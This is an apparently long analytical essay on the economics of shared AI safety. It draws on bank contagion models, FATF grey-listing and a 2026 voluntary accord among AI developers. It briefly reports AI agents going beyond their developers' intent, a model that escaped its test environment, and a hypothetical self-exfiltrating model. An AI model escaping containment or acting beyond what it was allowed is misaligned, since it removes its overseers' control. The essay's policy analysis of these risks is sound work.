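Barrett's last-country problem also takes a different form in AI. A country's own risk falls as its neighbours eliminate a disease, but a permissive developer sees more misuse when other developers tighten their refusals, because misusers move to it. The added misuse could bring lawsuits and regulation, which would give the developer more reason to tighten its own refusals, though it could also gain honest customers who were tired of refusals elsewhere and so have less reason to change. Which effect is larger depends on whether anyone holds the developer responsible for the harm.

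Checking AI safeguards is easier than checking for disease in one respect, because an evaluator can test a public AI service on any day without waiting for somebody to fall ill. But the evaluator cannot test private copies of an open model. A developer can weaken its safeguards in the next update, so a good result is little evidence of how the service will behave the following year.

The largest difference is that eradication ends the work. In the earlier example, nine countries could pay the last one 10 per inhabitant and never pay again. An AI developer has to maintain its filters, fix jailbreaks and test new models for as long as it operates. If doing this properly left it 0.5 worse off each year, the present value of the loss would also be 10 at a 5 per cent discount rate. But others would have to renew the payment every year, and any of them could stop contributing and rely on the rest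 to pay.

There is also no fixed list of AI developers to work through. The polio campaign started with 125 endemic countries and has two left, and a country cleared of the virus stays clear unless someone brings the virus back. More developers become able to build a dangerous model as the technology gets cheaper, so the developer that most needs help or pressure next year may not exist yet.

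## Bank contagion and financial-crime rules

Bank regulation, like AI safety, is never finished. Financial stability is a weakest-link good in only some crises. In those, the most reckless bank sets everyone's level of safety, because bank failures can spread from one institution to the next. The weakest-link description fits money laundering better, because criminals can look for the country with the laxest rules.

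### Three banks and one bad loss

Suppose three banks, A, B and C, each have investments that pay 110 today and each owe their depositors 100. Each bank also owes 20 to each of the other two, so it owes 40 and expects to receive 40. That leaves every bank with a buffer of 10. The buffer represents capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before anyone else's does.

If A loses 24 on its investments, it has 86 left, plus 40 from B and C. It pays its depositors first and has 26 for the other banks instead of the 40 it owes them. B and C each lose 7, which their buffers absorb, so only A fails.

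If A loses 45 instead, B and C lose more than their buffers and cannot pay their own debts in full. Their missed payments leave A with even less, and all three banks fail. Their buffers add up to 30, so A's depositors lose the remaining 15.

The outcome also depends on who owes money to whom. In a ring, A owes 40 to B, B owes 40 to C, and C owes 40 to A. In the last row of the table, A and B each owe the other 40, and C has no debts to or from either.

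| Debts between banks | If A loses 24 | If A loses 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank owes both others | A fails; depositors lose nothing | All three fail; A's depositors lose 15 |
| Ring | A and B fail; depositors lose nothing | All three fail; A's depositors lose 15 |
| Only A and B are linked | A and B fail; A's depositors lose 4 | A and B fail; A's depositors lose 25 |

Spreading the debts among all the banks works best for the small loss. With the large loss, keeping C separate saves C, but A's depositors lose more because C's buffer no longer absorbs part of the loss.

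Suppose every bank owes both others and A loses 32, which is 2 more than the buffers can cover. All three banks fail and A's depositors lose 2. We can apply the one-unit test from the first section, using a change of 3 instead of 1. If any one of the banks had held 3 more, the depositors would have lost nothing, so their protection is a threshold good that depends on the total buffer. The number of failures depends on which bank holds the extra 3, which would save both B and C if A held it but only B if B held it.

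One bank's thin buffer does not make the whole system equally weak. If B had a buffer of 3 and C had 17, a loss of 24 at A would cause both A and B to fail, but C would survive and no depositor would lose anything.

### When links between banks help

*Financial Contagion* (Allen and Gale, 2000) explains why banks take on these links. Its model has four regions. At any time, customers in two regions want to withdraw more than usual and customers in the other two want to withdraw less. Banks therefore hold deposits in each other's regions and draw on them when they run short. This works only while the system as a whole has enough cash, because the deposits move cash between regions without adding to the total.

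If total withdrawals exceed the available cash, banks must sell long-term investments early, at a loss. Every bank prefers to draw on its deposits at other banks first, but these claims cancel out when all the banks use them at once. If every region is linked to every other, each has to sell a little, and that may be enough to end the crisis. If regions are linked only to their neighbours, banks further away can avoid selling until the trouble reaches them, which Allen and Gale describe as a free-rider problem. They show that the same shock can spread from region to region when only neighbours are linked, but do no such damage when all regions are linked.

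Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, find that this advantage of dense links disappears once a loss is large enough. In their basic model, n identical banks each have a buffer of a − v, where a is the normal return on investments and v is what the bank owes depositors and other creditors with first claim. One bank suffers a loss of ε. The critical size is

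ε* = n(a − v),

the total of all the buffers, or 30 in the three-bank example. If the banks owe each other enough, a network in which everyone lends to everyone is the safest arrangement below ε* and a ring is the most fragile. Above ε*, these two networks are equally bad, and a system made up of groups with only weak ties between them does better.

If p banks suffer losses together, the critical size falls to n(a − v)/p for each of them, so losses of just over 15 each at two of the three banks would be enough. Larger debts between banks also make contagion more likely, whatever the pattern of those debts.

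When a loss is above the critical size, the position of the bank that suffers it also matters. Acemoglu and colleagues measure how closely each bank depends on that bank, counting indirect chains of debt as well as direct loans. The most dangerous bank to lose is the one closest to all the others on this measure. They warn that several popular measures of a bank's importance in a network may identify the wrong bank.

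In both models, losses spread through banks' claims on one another. Allen and Gale deliberately leave out another channel, in which people treat trouble at one bank as a sign of trouble at others and withdraw their money. Through this channel, a small, weak bank could do damage out of proportion to its debts.

### September 2008

The failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers on September 15, 2008 is a good test of whether a banking system is always only as safe as its weakest bank. If it were, the system would have collapsed long before then. Twenty-five US banks with insured deposits failed in 2008 and 140 in 2009, but most were small, and few of their failures did much harm to banks elsewhere.

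Lehman was much larger, with more than $600 billion in assets, and it failed when many other banks had already lost heavily on mortgages. In the model's terms, the loss was large and came when many institutions' buffers were already thin.

Some of the damage spread through unpaid debts. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund that investors used almost like a bank account, held $785 million of Lehman's debt. This was just over 1 per cent of its assets, but the fund had almost no buffer, and on September 16 it announced that its shares were worth 97 cents instead of a dollar.

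Investors then took hundreds of billions of dollars out of similar funds, including many that had lost nothing on Lehman. The run stopped after the US Treasury offered to guarantee money-market funds. The weakest-link label fits better here, because one fund's losses made investors lose confidence in the others.

The insurance company AIG mattered because of its position. It had promised to cover large banks' losses on mortgage-related securities, so its failure would have hurt many of them at once. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend it up to $85 billion on the same day that the Reserve Primary Fund announced its loss. Nobody can know how far the crisis would have spread without that loan, so the episode is weaker evidence for the model's account of position than for its account of size.

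### Capital rules and rescue loans

The Basel accords, which began in 1988, are the main international standards for bank capital. They set a minimum level of capital relative to a bank's assets, counting riskier assets more heavily. Under the version that followed the 2008 crisis, banks need common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, worth at least 4.5 per cent of these weighted assets, and a further 2.5 per cent to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses. The accords have no legal force until countries write them into their own rules.

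Here a common minimum mainly counters free riding, although it looks like a remedy for a weakest-link good. In the earlier example, B's extra 3 protects A's depositors as well as B's owners, but B's owners pay for all of it. In a working paper of the same title, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2013) show that banks may take account of how their failure would affect their immediate creditors but ignore the effect on everyone else. A minimum makes banks hold more capital than they would choose to. Applying it to every bank also helps, because extra capital does most good at the bank that suffers the loss, and regulators do not know in advance which bank that will be.

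A bank's position in the financial network calls for a different rule. *Networks* (2016), a survey of economic research, describes how worries about banks being too big to fail developed into worries about their being "too interconnected to fail". The Basel rules now require the most important international banks to hold extra capital, starting at 1 per cent of risk-weighted assets and rising with a bank's size, its links to other institutions and the difficulty of replacing its services. The US Dodd-Frank Act also limits a financial firm's exposure to any single counterparty. Such limits spread losses more widely, which helps against small shocks but could make a very large one worse.

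When the buffers run out, a central bank can act as lender of last resort by lending to banks that are short of cash but have sound assets. Suppose B and C are also each due to receive 20 next year from loans they cannot sell today. After A's loss of 45, a central bank could lend each of them 7.5 against that future income. B and C could then pay all their debts, which would let A repay its depositors in full. Lending a total of 15 would save two banks, and B and C could repay it next year.

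A lender of last resort is a best-shot remedy, because one central bank that can create the currency is enough. During the crisis, the Federal Reserve lent dollars to other central banks, which lent them to banks in their own countries. But banks that expect to be rescued have less reason to keep large buffers, so having a lender of last resort makes minimum capital rules more necessary.

### How a country gets on the grey list

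Money laundering disguises the proceeds of crime as lawful income. Launderers, unlike bad loans, can choose where to go, so stricter checks in some countries may only move the money to countries with weaker checks.

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to deal with this. It sets minimum standards, and countries review each other against them. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, describes the process. A team of about five legal, financial and law-enforcement experts studies a country's laws and records, then visits for about ten working days. At least 27 weeks later, FATF's members discuss the team's report and decide on the final text.

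FATF updates two public lists three times a year. Countries on the grey list have serious weaknesses but, according to FATF's *grey list* (2026), have committed to fix them by agreed deadlines. The blacklist is for countries that have made too little progress or are not cooperating. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) had 22 countries and territories on the grey list in June, including Haiti, Yemen, Kuwait and Monaco. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco came off the grey list on October 30, while Iran, North Korea and Myanmar stayed on the blacklist.

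Many banks use automated systems to rate each country's risk, and they update the ratings when FATF publishes its grey list. Although grey-listing does not prohibit any transaction, a bank may then check payments more thoroughly, lower its limits or end its relationships with banks in the listed country. Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) argues that this pressure changes policy when countries are competing for money from banks and investors.

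### How much grey-listing costs

The best-known estimate of the effect on investment comes from an International Monetary Fund paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), which covers mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because political or economic trouble might both reduce investment in a country and put it on the list.

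To deal with this, they used lasso, a machine-learning method that picks a small number of useful variables from a large set. They started with 2,842 candidates, such as credit ratings, exchange rates and US interest rates. They ran lasso once to find variables that predicted capital inflows and again to find variables that predicted grey-listing. Then they estimated the effect of grey-listing while controlling for every variable that either search selected.

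Capital inflows were lower by 7.6 per cent of GDP around the time of listing (95 per cent confidence interval: 4.6 to 10.5 per cent). Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 to 4 per cent of GDP.

These percentages are of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, the central estimate means that about $1.9 billion less comes in from abroad each quarter around the time of the listing. Much of this money would have been loans or investments on which foreigners expected a return, so the country does not lose $1.9 billion of income.

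The estimate is less precise than the confidence interval suggests. Only 28 of the 81 countries in the final sample had been on the list, and the listing periods made up about 0.7 per cent of the observations. The estimate also changes with the length of the period studied around the listing, from 4.8 per cent with one quarter either side to 8.2 per cent with four. Kida and Paetzold acknowledge that several earlier studies had found small effects or none.

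Later evidence points to a smaller effect. Lagarda and Verastegui applied lasso and a more flexible machine-learning method to data on 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list. They found that bank and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or about $0.3 to $0.65 billion a quarter in the $100 billion economy. They also looked for a sudden change at the date of publication, since banks may start to pull back while FATF is still reviewing a country. Inflows dropped by a further 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at that date, so the formal listing itself seems to matter.

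Estimates in this field are sensitive to the choice of sample. In one influential analysis, listing seemed to reduce cross-border bank lending by about 15 per cent, but missing data had left only ten listed countries in the sample. With all 47 included, the fall was 2 or 3 per cent and no longer statistically significant. A weak effect would not be surprising, because banks also consult many other lists and buy detailed information about individual customers.

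The evidence makes some loss of investment likely, but gives little support for treating 7.6 per cent as typical. Listing could still influence governments that believe it will be expensive. If fear of the list leads a country to reform before FATF lists it, neither study measures that effect.

Neither study measures money laundering. Kida and Paetzold found signs that a small part of the missing money had moved to informal channels, where it is harder to trace. A drop in recorded investment is therefore poor evidence of a drop in dirty money.

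### Poor countries and paper compliance

Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 2.5 per cent of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies, compared with 1.2 per cent in advanced ones. Coming off the list restored only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost flows, perhaps because banks that have ended a relationship are slow to rebuild it.

Some of these countries resemble those that struggled to eliminate polio because they lacked staff and money. A government at war cannot easily train bank inspectors, however much investment it stands to lose. Lagarda and Verastegui also cite research linking grey-listing to lower development aid and less lending from international institutions. If that link is causal, the penalty takes resources away from the countries that most need help to comply.

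A government can also pass the required laws without enforcing them. Lagarda and Verastegui cite an argument that listing can trap developing countries in a cycle of superficial compliance that still has real economic costs. FATF's latest round of reviews, which began in late 2025 and will last nearly six years, puts more weight on whether a country's rules work in practice. Even a listed country may reform slowly. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) report in Reuters' *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that FATF put Vietnam "on notice" in October for its slow progress.

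### When the laggard needs the market

A minimum standard backed by the threat of losing market access can raise the weakest contributor's effort, but only if that contributor would lose more from exclusion than from complying. Lagarda and Verastegui find a modest difference that fits this, with capital inflows falling by 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP in economies more open to trade and by 2.1 per cent in less open ones. Iran and North Korea, which have little access to international finance left to lose, remain on the blacklist.

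Proposals to make access to AI markets depend on safety standards are subject to the same condition. Suppose meeting a standard would cost a developer $20 million a year. The developer will comply if it earns $100 million a year from customers in countries that enforce the standard, but if it earns only $5 million from them, it will give up those customers and change nothing.

Exclusion also weakens a lax bank more than it does a lax AI model. Launderers usually want to spend or invest their money in large economies, so a country whose banks are cut off from those economies becomes less useful to them. Exclusion does nothing to private copies of an open-weight model, so the threat of exclusion has to deter the developer before it publishes the weights.

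The threat could work on a developer like Z.ai if the developer wants foreign businesses to pay for its hosted service. Cloud companies and large customers could act as banks do for FATF by refusing to host or buy models that fail an agreed test. They would have little influence over a developer that relies on domestic customers or government funding.

AI reviews would also have to be much faster than FATF's. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 a little over ten weeks after it released GLM-5.2. If reviewers waited 27 weeks between examining a model and discussing their report, they would often be judging a model that its developer had already replaced.

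The tests would have to be hard to pass through formal compliance alone. GLM-5.2 would have done well on a standard that tested only openly malicious requests, but an attacker can avoid such refusals by not stating a malicious purpose. A demanding standard could be too expensive for small developers with safe products, much as grey-listing can cut off honest businesses in poor countries from banking services. Shared tests and free technical help would lower that cost without lowering the standard.

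## Commitments among AI developers in 2026

In late 2026, leading American AI developers made voluntary promises to the White House, and some called for the industry to slow down together. AI has no counterpart to FATF, which checks countries against common standards and names those that fall short.

### What six companies promised

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes Elon Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports.

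The accord is under 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies should ensure that their systems do not hack others "in unintended ways". The accord has no penalties or deadlines, as Stan (2026) notes in *‘This is a start’*. That title quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who drafted the accord and hoped that "the whole industry could come to" it.

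The deadlines, listed in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), followed on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

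Both deadlines are easy to meet. A company can meet the first by signing a contract with an auditor, since nobody has set a date for the audit itself. For the second, the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which seems to let each company write its own. The Basel rules give every bank the same minimum, whereas six companies writing separate minimums could leave the lowest one very low.

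### Who stays outside, and when it matters

Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but their companies did not sign. The French developer Mistral did not sign either, nor did Z.ai, Moonshot AI or the other Chinese developers of open-weight models. Trump showed little interest in including China. The US and Chinese governments had agreed a week earlier to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but he told reporters, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

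These absences matter least for accidents. MacCarthy lists recent cases in which AI agents went beyond what their developers intended, and most involved closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, three companies that have signed. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though it did not enter anyone else's system. If signatories' models cause 80 per cent of such accidents and the new controls prevent half of those, the total falls by 40 per cent. If every other developer adopted the controls too, the reduction would rise only to 50 per cent.

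Z.ai's absence from the accord matters far more than Amazon's when attackers look for the most permissive model. An audit of Anthropic does not hinder an attacker who can run GLM-5.3 privately. Amazon's signature would change little unless its models were both capable enough for the attack and easier to misuse than Z.ai's. Withholding a finished model has the same weakness, because any capable developer outside the accord can publish an equivalent.

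For monitoring, however, Amazon and Microsoft matter because of their data centers. MacCarthy points out that people who want to use an open model but don't own the hardware often need to rent servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Of those three, only Google has signed. Cloud companies see less of a customer's activity than providers of hosted models do, but for some users of open models they may be the only outsiders who see any of it.

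### The fastest developer sets the pace

Separately from the accord, which concerns how companies control their models, developers are debating how fast to make models more capable. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, record that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

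OpenAI made its own proposal on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They use the term for AI far beyond human ability. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows, and developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, which they call "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make".

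Shared limits work only if every leading developer takes part, because the most capable model sets the frontier. In a hypothetical example with three developers, A is two months of full-speed work ahead of B and 20 months ahead of C.

| Who slows to half speed | What happens next | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| A | B draws level after 4 months and sets the pace | 2 months |
| A and B | C draws level after 40 months and sets the pace | 20 months |
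| B or C alone | A continues as before | None |

A slowdown can delay the frontier only by the participants' lead over the nearest developer that refuses to join. Restraint is therefore a weakest-link good among developers able to lead, and a developer far behind does not limit the delay until it catches up. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly four to eight months on the cyber tests described earlier. If open-weight developers kept going at full speed, a slowdown by the American leaders alone could delay new cyber abilities by about that long. The delay could be longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because they would then slow down too.

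OpenAI has slowed down on its own at least once, halting the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord. Altman said that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". But according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks that although the laboratories want to slow down, a company that does so alone risks handing control of the technology to whoever doesn't.

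### One number or several

An agreement on pace needs a way to measure pace. Pachocki proposed perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it has never seen. A lower score means better prediction. He argues that ordinary benchmarks are open to interpretation and that developers can game them.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, reports some of the scores OpenAI published on a logarithmic version of the scale. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Pachocki writes that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to emerge below 0.8.

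If these are natural logarithms averaged over the pieces of text, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece a probability of about 37 per cent, GPT-4 about 40 per cent, and one recent model, which scored 0.76, about 47 per cent. Small differences in score therefore correspond to large differences in ability, and a limit would have to be precise to two decimal places. Developers would also need to use the same test text, divided in the same way, for their scores to be comparable.

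Anthropic's chief scientific officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. He welcomed the effort but objected that perplexity does not track a model's full range of abilities and that developers can game it too. He also said that limiting it could push developers towards post-training, the later stage in which they teach a model to follow instructions, solve problems and act as an agent. Two developers could stop at the same perplexity, and one could still go on to make its model much better at hacking. Anthropic prefers to compare several measures, though it has also shared its own perplexity scores.

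Several measures are harder to evade than one, but developers would have to agree on a limit for each and decide what happens when a model passes one but not another. A single number gives everyone an obvious place to stop, and without one the weakest-link groups in Carlsson and colleagues' experiment almost always failed. Developers could compromise by using perplexity as an early warning and pausing if a model scores high on any test of dangerous abilities.

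### When racing and pacing can both last

Even with a perfect measure, a company might break an agreement to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability, A₁ or A₂, is its speed added up over time, and the frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

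There is no danger while the frontier stays at or below the threshold. Above it, the firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and this risk may rise with the distance. Until then, firm 1 earns profits at the rate

exp(αA₁ − βA₂),

where α measures how much its own progress helps it and β how much its rival's progress hurts it. Firm 2's profits follow the same formula with the roles reversed. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

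In a simple example, a year of racing adds 20 percentage points to a firm's own profit growth and takes 10 points off its rival's. Safety advances at half of racing speed. The risk of disaster above the threshold is a constant 7 per cent a year, and the firms discount future profits at 15 per cent a year. Both firms start at the threshold. The table shows what the first firm can expect to earn, in years of its current profit, if neither firm ever changes its speed.

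| | Rival keeps pace with safety | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps pace with safety | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| Firm races | 14.3 | 8.3 |

If the firms had to choose once and for all, both would race, because racing gives a firm a higher payoff whatever its rival does. Each would end up with 8.3 instead of 10. Unlike a contributor in the first section's weakest-link model, who never gained by doing less than the others, a firm here does gain, because a firm that slows down loses customers as well as progress.

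The result changes if firms can see what their rivals do and respond. A firm that speeds up can then expect its rival to speed up too, so it gets about 8.3 instead of 14.3, less than the 10 it would get from pacing. Pacing is now an equilibrium, but so is racing, because a firm that slows down alone falls behind while its rival still advances the frontier to a dangerous level.

Pacing can last if the risk is at least (1 − g)(α − β), which is 5 per cent a year in the example. Racing remains an equilibrium as long as the risk is no more than (1 − g)α, which is 10 per cent a year. Fudenberg and Koh prove this for strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the threshold.

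The lower cutoff is the profit growth the firms give up by slowing together. Their profits grow by 5 per cent a year instead of 10, so slowing together is worthwhile only if it avoids a risk of at least 5 per cent. The upper cutoff is the profit growth a leader gives up by slowing while its rival races. The leader's own progress then adds 10 percentage points a year to its profit growth instead of 20. If the risk is above 10 per cent, a leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does, so racing from every position can no longer be an equilibrium.

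Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because firms have less to give up.

| Speed of safety progress, compared with racing | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | What can last at a 7 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% a year | 16% a year | Racing |
| 50% | 5% a year | 10% a year | Racing or pacing |
| 80% | 2% a year | 4% a year | Pacing |

Patience also helps if the risk rises with distance from the threshold, because the worst dangers come late in a race and impatient firms give them little weight. If the risk is constant, the discount rate does not affect the cutoffs. Fudenberg and Koh find that when risk rises steadily from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can race.

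The example also shows why starting a pause late is a problem. If the frontier is already past the threshold, existing models remain dangerous while the firms wait for safety to catch up, and profits stop growing. With these numbers, two evenly matched firms will pause only if they are less than about ten months of full-speed progress past the threshold; otherwise, both prefer to keep racing.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a rival can see a firm's progress only when the firm deploys a new model, a firm that speeds up in secret can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. At a risk of 7 per cent, pacing in the example survives a delay of up to about 4.7 years between development and deployment, but at 5.5 per cent it survives only about one year. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside each company could shorten the delay. The accord's auditors might be able to do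 this, but they report to a committee of the company's board, so rivals will learn about unreleased models only if the company shares what the auditors find.

### What the model leaves out

The model has only two firms, but in practice several developers could take the lead, and one that refuses to slow down could undo the restraint of the rest. The laboratory games suggest that trust becomes harder to sustain as the group grows.

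It also assumes that a disaster would end every firm's profits. Many AI disasters would mainly hurt other people. If only a quarter of them would ruin the developers, a yearly risk of 16 per cent to the public would be a 4 per cent risk to the firms. That is below the example's lower cutoff, so the firms would race. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that firms would find it easier to pace if they took account of harm to society.

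In the model, safety progress is fixed, so a firm cannot speed it up by moving staff from capabilities work to safety work. If it could, slowing down might bring the threshold closer. But a slowdown could also delay the threshold, because some safety research needs advanced models to study. Firms also know exactly where the threshold is in the model. Nobody knows this for real AI systems, and the experiments suggest that such uncertainty could be enough to prevent an agreement that depends on every participant.

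The danger of losing control of a system far more capable than any before it may depend only on the most capable model. If so, a firm that is behind adds none of this risk, however careless it is. The danger of misuse does not depend only on the most capable model, because open-weight models can help criminals even when they trail the frontier by months.

### No agreed response when prevention fails

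In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) examines what would happen if slowing down and other efforts to prevent disasters failed. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Mengesha finds that these policies work mainly inside each company and treat each type of hazard separately. Developers have no shared vocabulary for failures that cross from one field to another, no agreed way to raise an alarm, and no common knowledge of how the others would respond.

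One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further. It is unclear how serious this would be, and existing policies do not define what should trigger a response. Rival developers, cloud companies and governments might have to discuss it for the first time during the emergency.

Some policies take account of other companies, but not always in a way that strengthens safety. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This matches the weakest-link model, in which nobody gains by exceeding the lowest effort. The rule is reasonable for one company, but if every developer had it, one careless competitor could lead them all to lower their safeguards.

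Mengesha blames the gap partly on free riding. Companies also gain from vague commitments, because precise ones leave them less room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

Mengesha's proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a list of possible emergencies, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Companies might have to post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. Mengesha thinks that domestic or bilateral registries could start without a global agreement, and that even a few willing participants would benefit because each would know more about the others' plans.

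Mengesha also warns that companies might file impressive plans they could not carry out. The paper does not test the proposal. The closest evidence comes from Carlsson and colleagues' experiment, in which pledges helped, though not enough for weakest-link groups facing an unknown threshold.

### What a voluntary promise can change

A promise without penalties does not change what a company earns by breaking it, but it can change what companies expect of each other. It can thereby create what economists call a focal point, an outcome people settle on because each expects the others to do the same. Expectations matter most in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where either racing or pacing can last and the firms' expectations determine which one does. The bonuses in Brandts and Cooper's experiment seem to have worked in this way, more as a signal than as a reward.

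Below the lower cutoff, firms would break a promise to slow down, because each would do better by racing even if its rival responded. A pledge is therefore a poor substitute for making disasters more costly to developers or speeding up safety research, either of which could move developers into the range where a pledge works.

The accord may bind only companies that were already careful. Rugaber and colleagues report that the signatories were already doing some of what they promised, or had committed to it before. They quote Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubts that the government should put "so much faith in self-policing", and Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, who wants legal liability and regulation instead. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a moral obligation is unlikely to deter a company that expects to profit by ignoring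 it.

SpaceX's signature is some evidence to the contrary. Its subsidiary xAI made Grok-4, which scored below two open-weight models in the safety comparison from late 2025. If the accord led xAI to match the other signatories, it would strengthen the weakest safeguards among the six. But signing the accord and hiring an auditor by December 31 require little of a company. The auditors' findings, and whether xAI or any other signatory changes a model in response, would be much better evidence, but the companies have not said when the audits will be finished or whether they will publish them.

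## Which arrangements suit which type

A voluntary accord can change what developers expect of one another, but mistaken expectations are only one reason shared safety falls short. Someone choosing a remedy needs to know both the aggregation rule and why the contributor who matters most does too little.

| Property | Threat | Aggregation rule | What makes it milder | Usual cause of failure | Fitting remedy |
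|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | People who try several models | Weakest-link among models capable enough to help | Misusers who stay with one service | The developer bears little of the harm | Liability below a standard of care; tests before weights are published |
| Preventing accidents | AI agents that misbehave unprompted | Sum weighted by use | Already additive, unless one accident could be catastrophic | Developers bear the cost and share the benefit | Liability; rules for the most-used models |
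| Withholding a capability | Release by any holder | Weakest-link | Uncertain release dates | One holder gains by releasing | Agreement among all holders; faster defense |
| Catching misusers | Misusers who choose a provider | Weaker-link | Shared warnings; secret detection methods | The least watchful provider lacks staff or a motive | Shared tools and a minimum standard |
| Reporting incidents | New tactics | Summation | Already additive | Free riding | A legal duty to report |
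| Tracking capabilities | Abilities nobody has measured | Better-shot | Evaluators who test different things | Evaluators lack money or access | Concentrated funding and guaranteed access |
| Fixing software flaws | Attackers who need only one flaw | Summation within each stage | Already additive | Too little money for checking and repair | Pooled funding for the slowest stage |
| Discovering safety methods | Failures nobody can yet prevent | Best-shot | Methods that suit different models | Developers keep valuable methods secret | Prizes and grants that require publication |
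| Slowing development | A race for the lead | Weakest-link among developers able to lead | None while a close rival keeps racing | Firms gain by speeding up unseen | Mutual monitoring; agreement among all likely leaders |
| Eradicating polio | A virus that crosses borders | Weakest-link | Even mixing of populations | The last countries cannot finish | Money and practical help |
| Keeping banks stable | A loss larger than one bank's buffer | Threshold set by the total of all buffers | Widely spread debts, if the loss is small | Owners ignore losses elsewhere | Minimum capital and a lender of last resort |
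| Stopping money laundering | Launderers who choose a country | Weakest-link | Launderers' need for large economies | Some countries lack staff and others lack a motive | Standards tied to market access, with help |

### Paying for the laggard's effort

In the first section's example, a working system is worth 1 to each of five developers, and its reliability depends on the lowest effort any of them makes. Each unit of effort a developer makes reduces its own payoff, by 0.1 for four of them and by 0.5 for the fifth. The fifth stops at 0.69 units, so the system works with a probability of 0.5. The group would do best if every developer made 1.71 units of effort, which would raise the probability to 0.82.

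Each developer stops adding effort when the chance of failure, exp(−x) where x is the lowest effort any developer makes, falls to its own unit cost. A subsidy of 0.32 a unit, or about 0.55 in total, would cut the fifth developer's unit cost to 0.18, and it would then raise its effort to 1.71. The other four would then have reason to match it. After paying for their extra effort, they would gain about 0.87 between them, so they could fund the subsidy and still be better off.

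Spending the 0.55 on one of the four low-cost developers would change nothing. Under summation, however, cutting a low-cost developer's unit cost to 0.02 would raise total effort from 2.30 to 3.91, and the probability of success from 0.90 to 0.98. Cutting the fifth developer's unit cost to 0.18 would have no effect, because the others can do the same work for 0.1. A funder who mistakes one rule for the other could therefore spend the whole budget without any effect.

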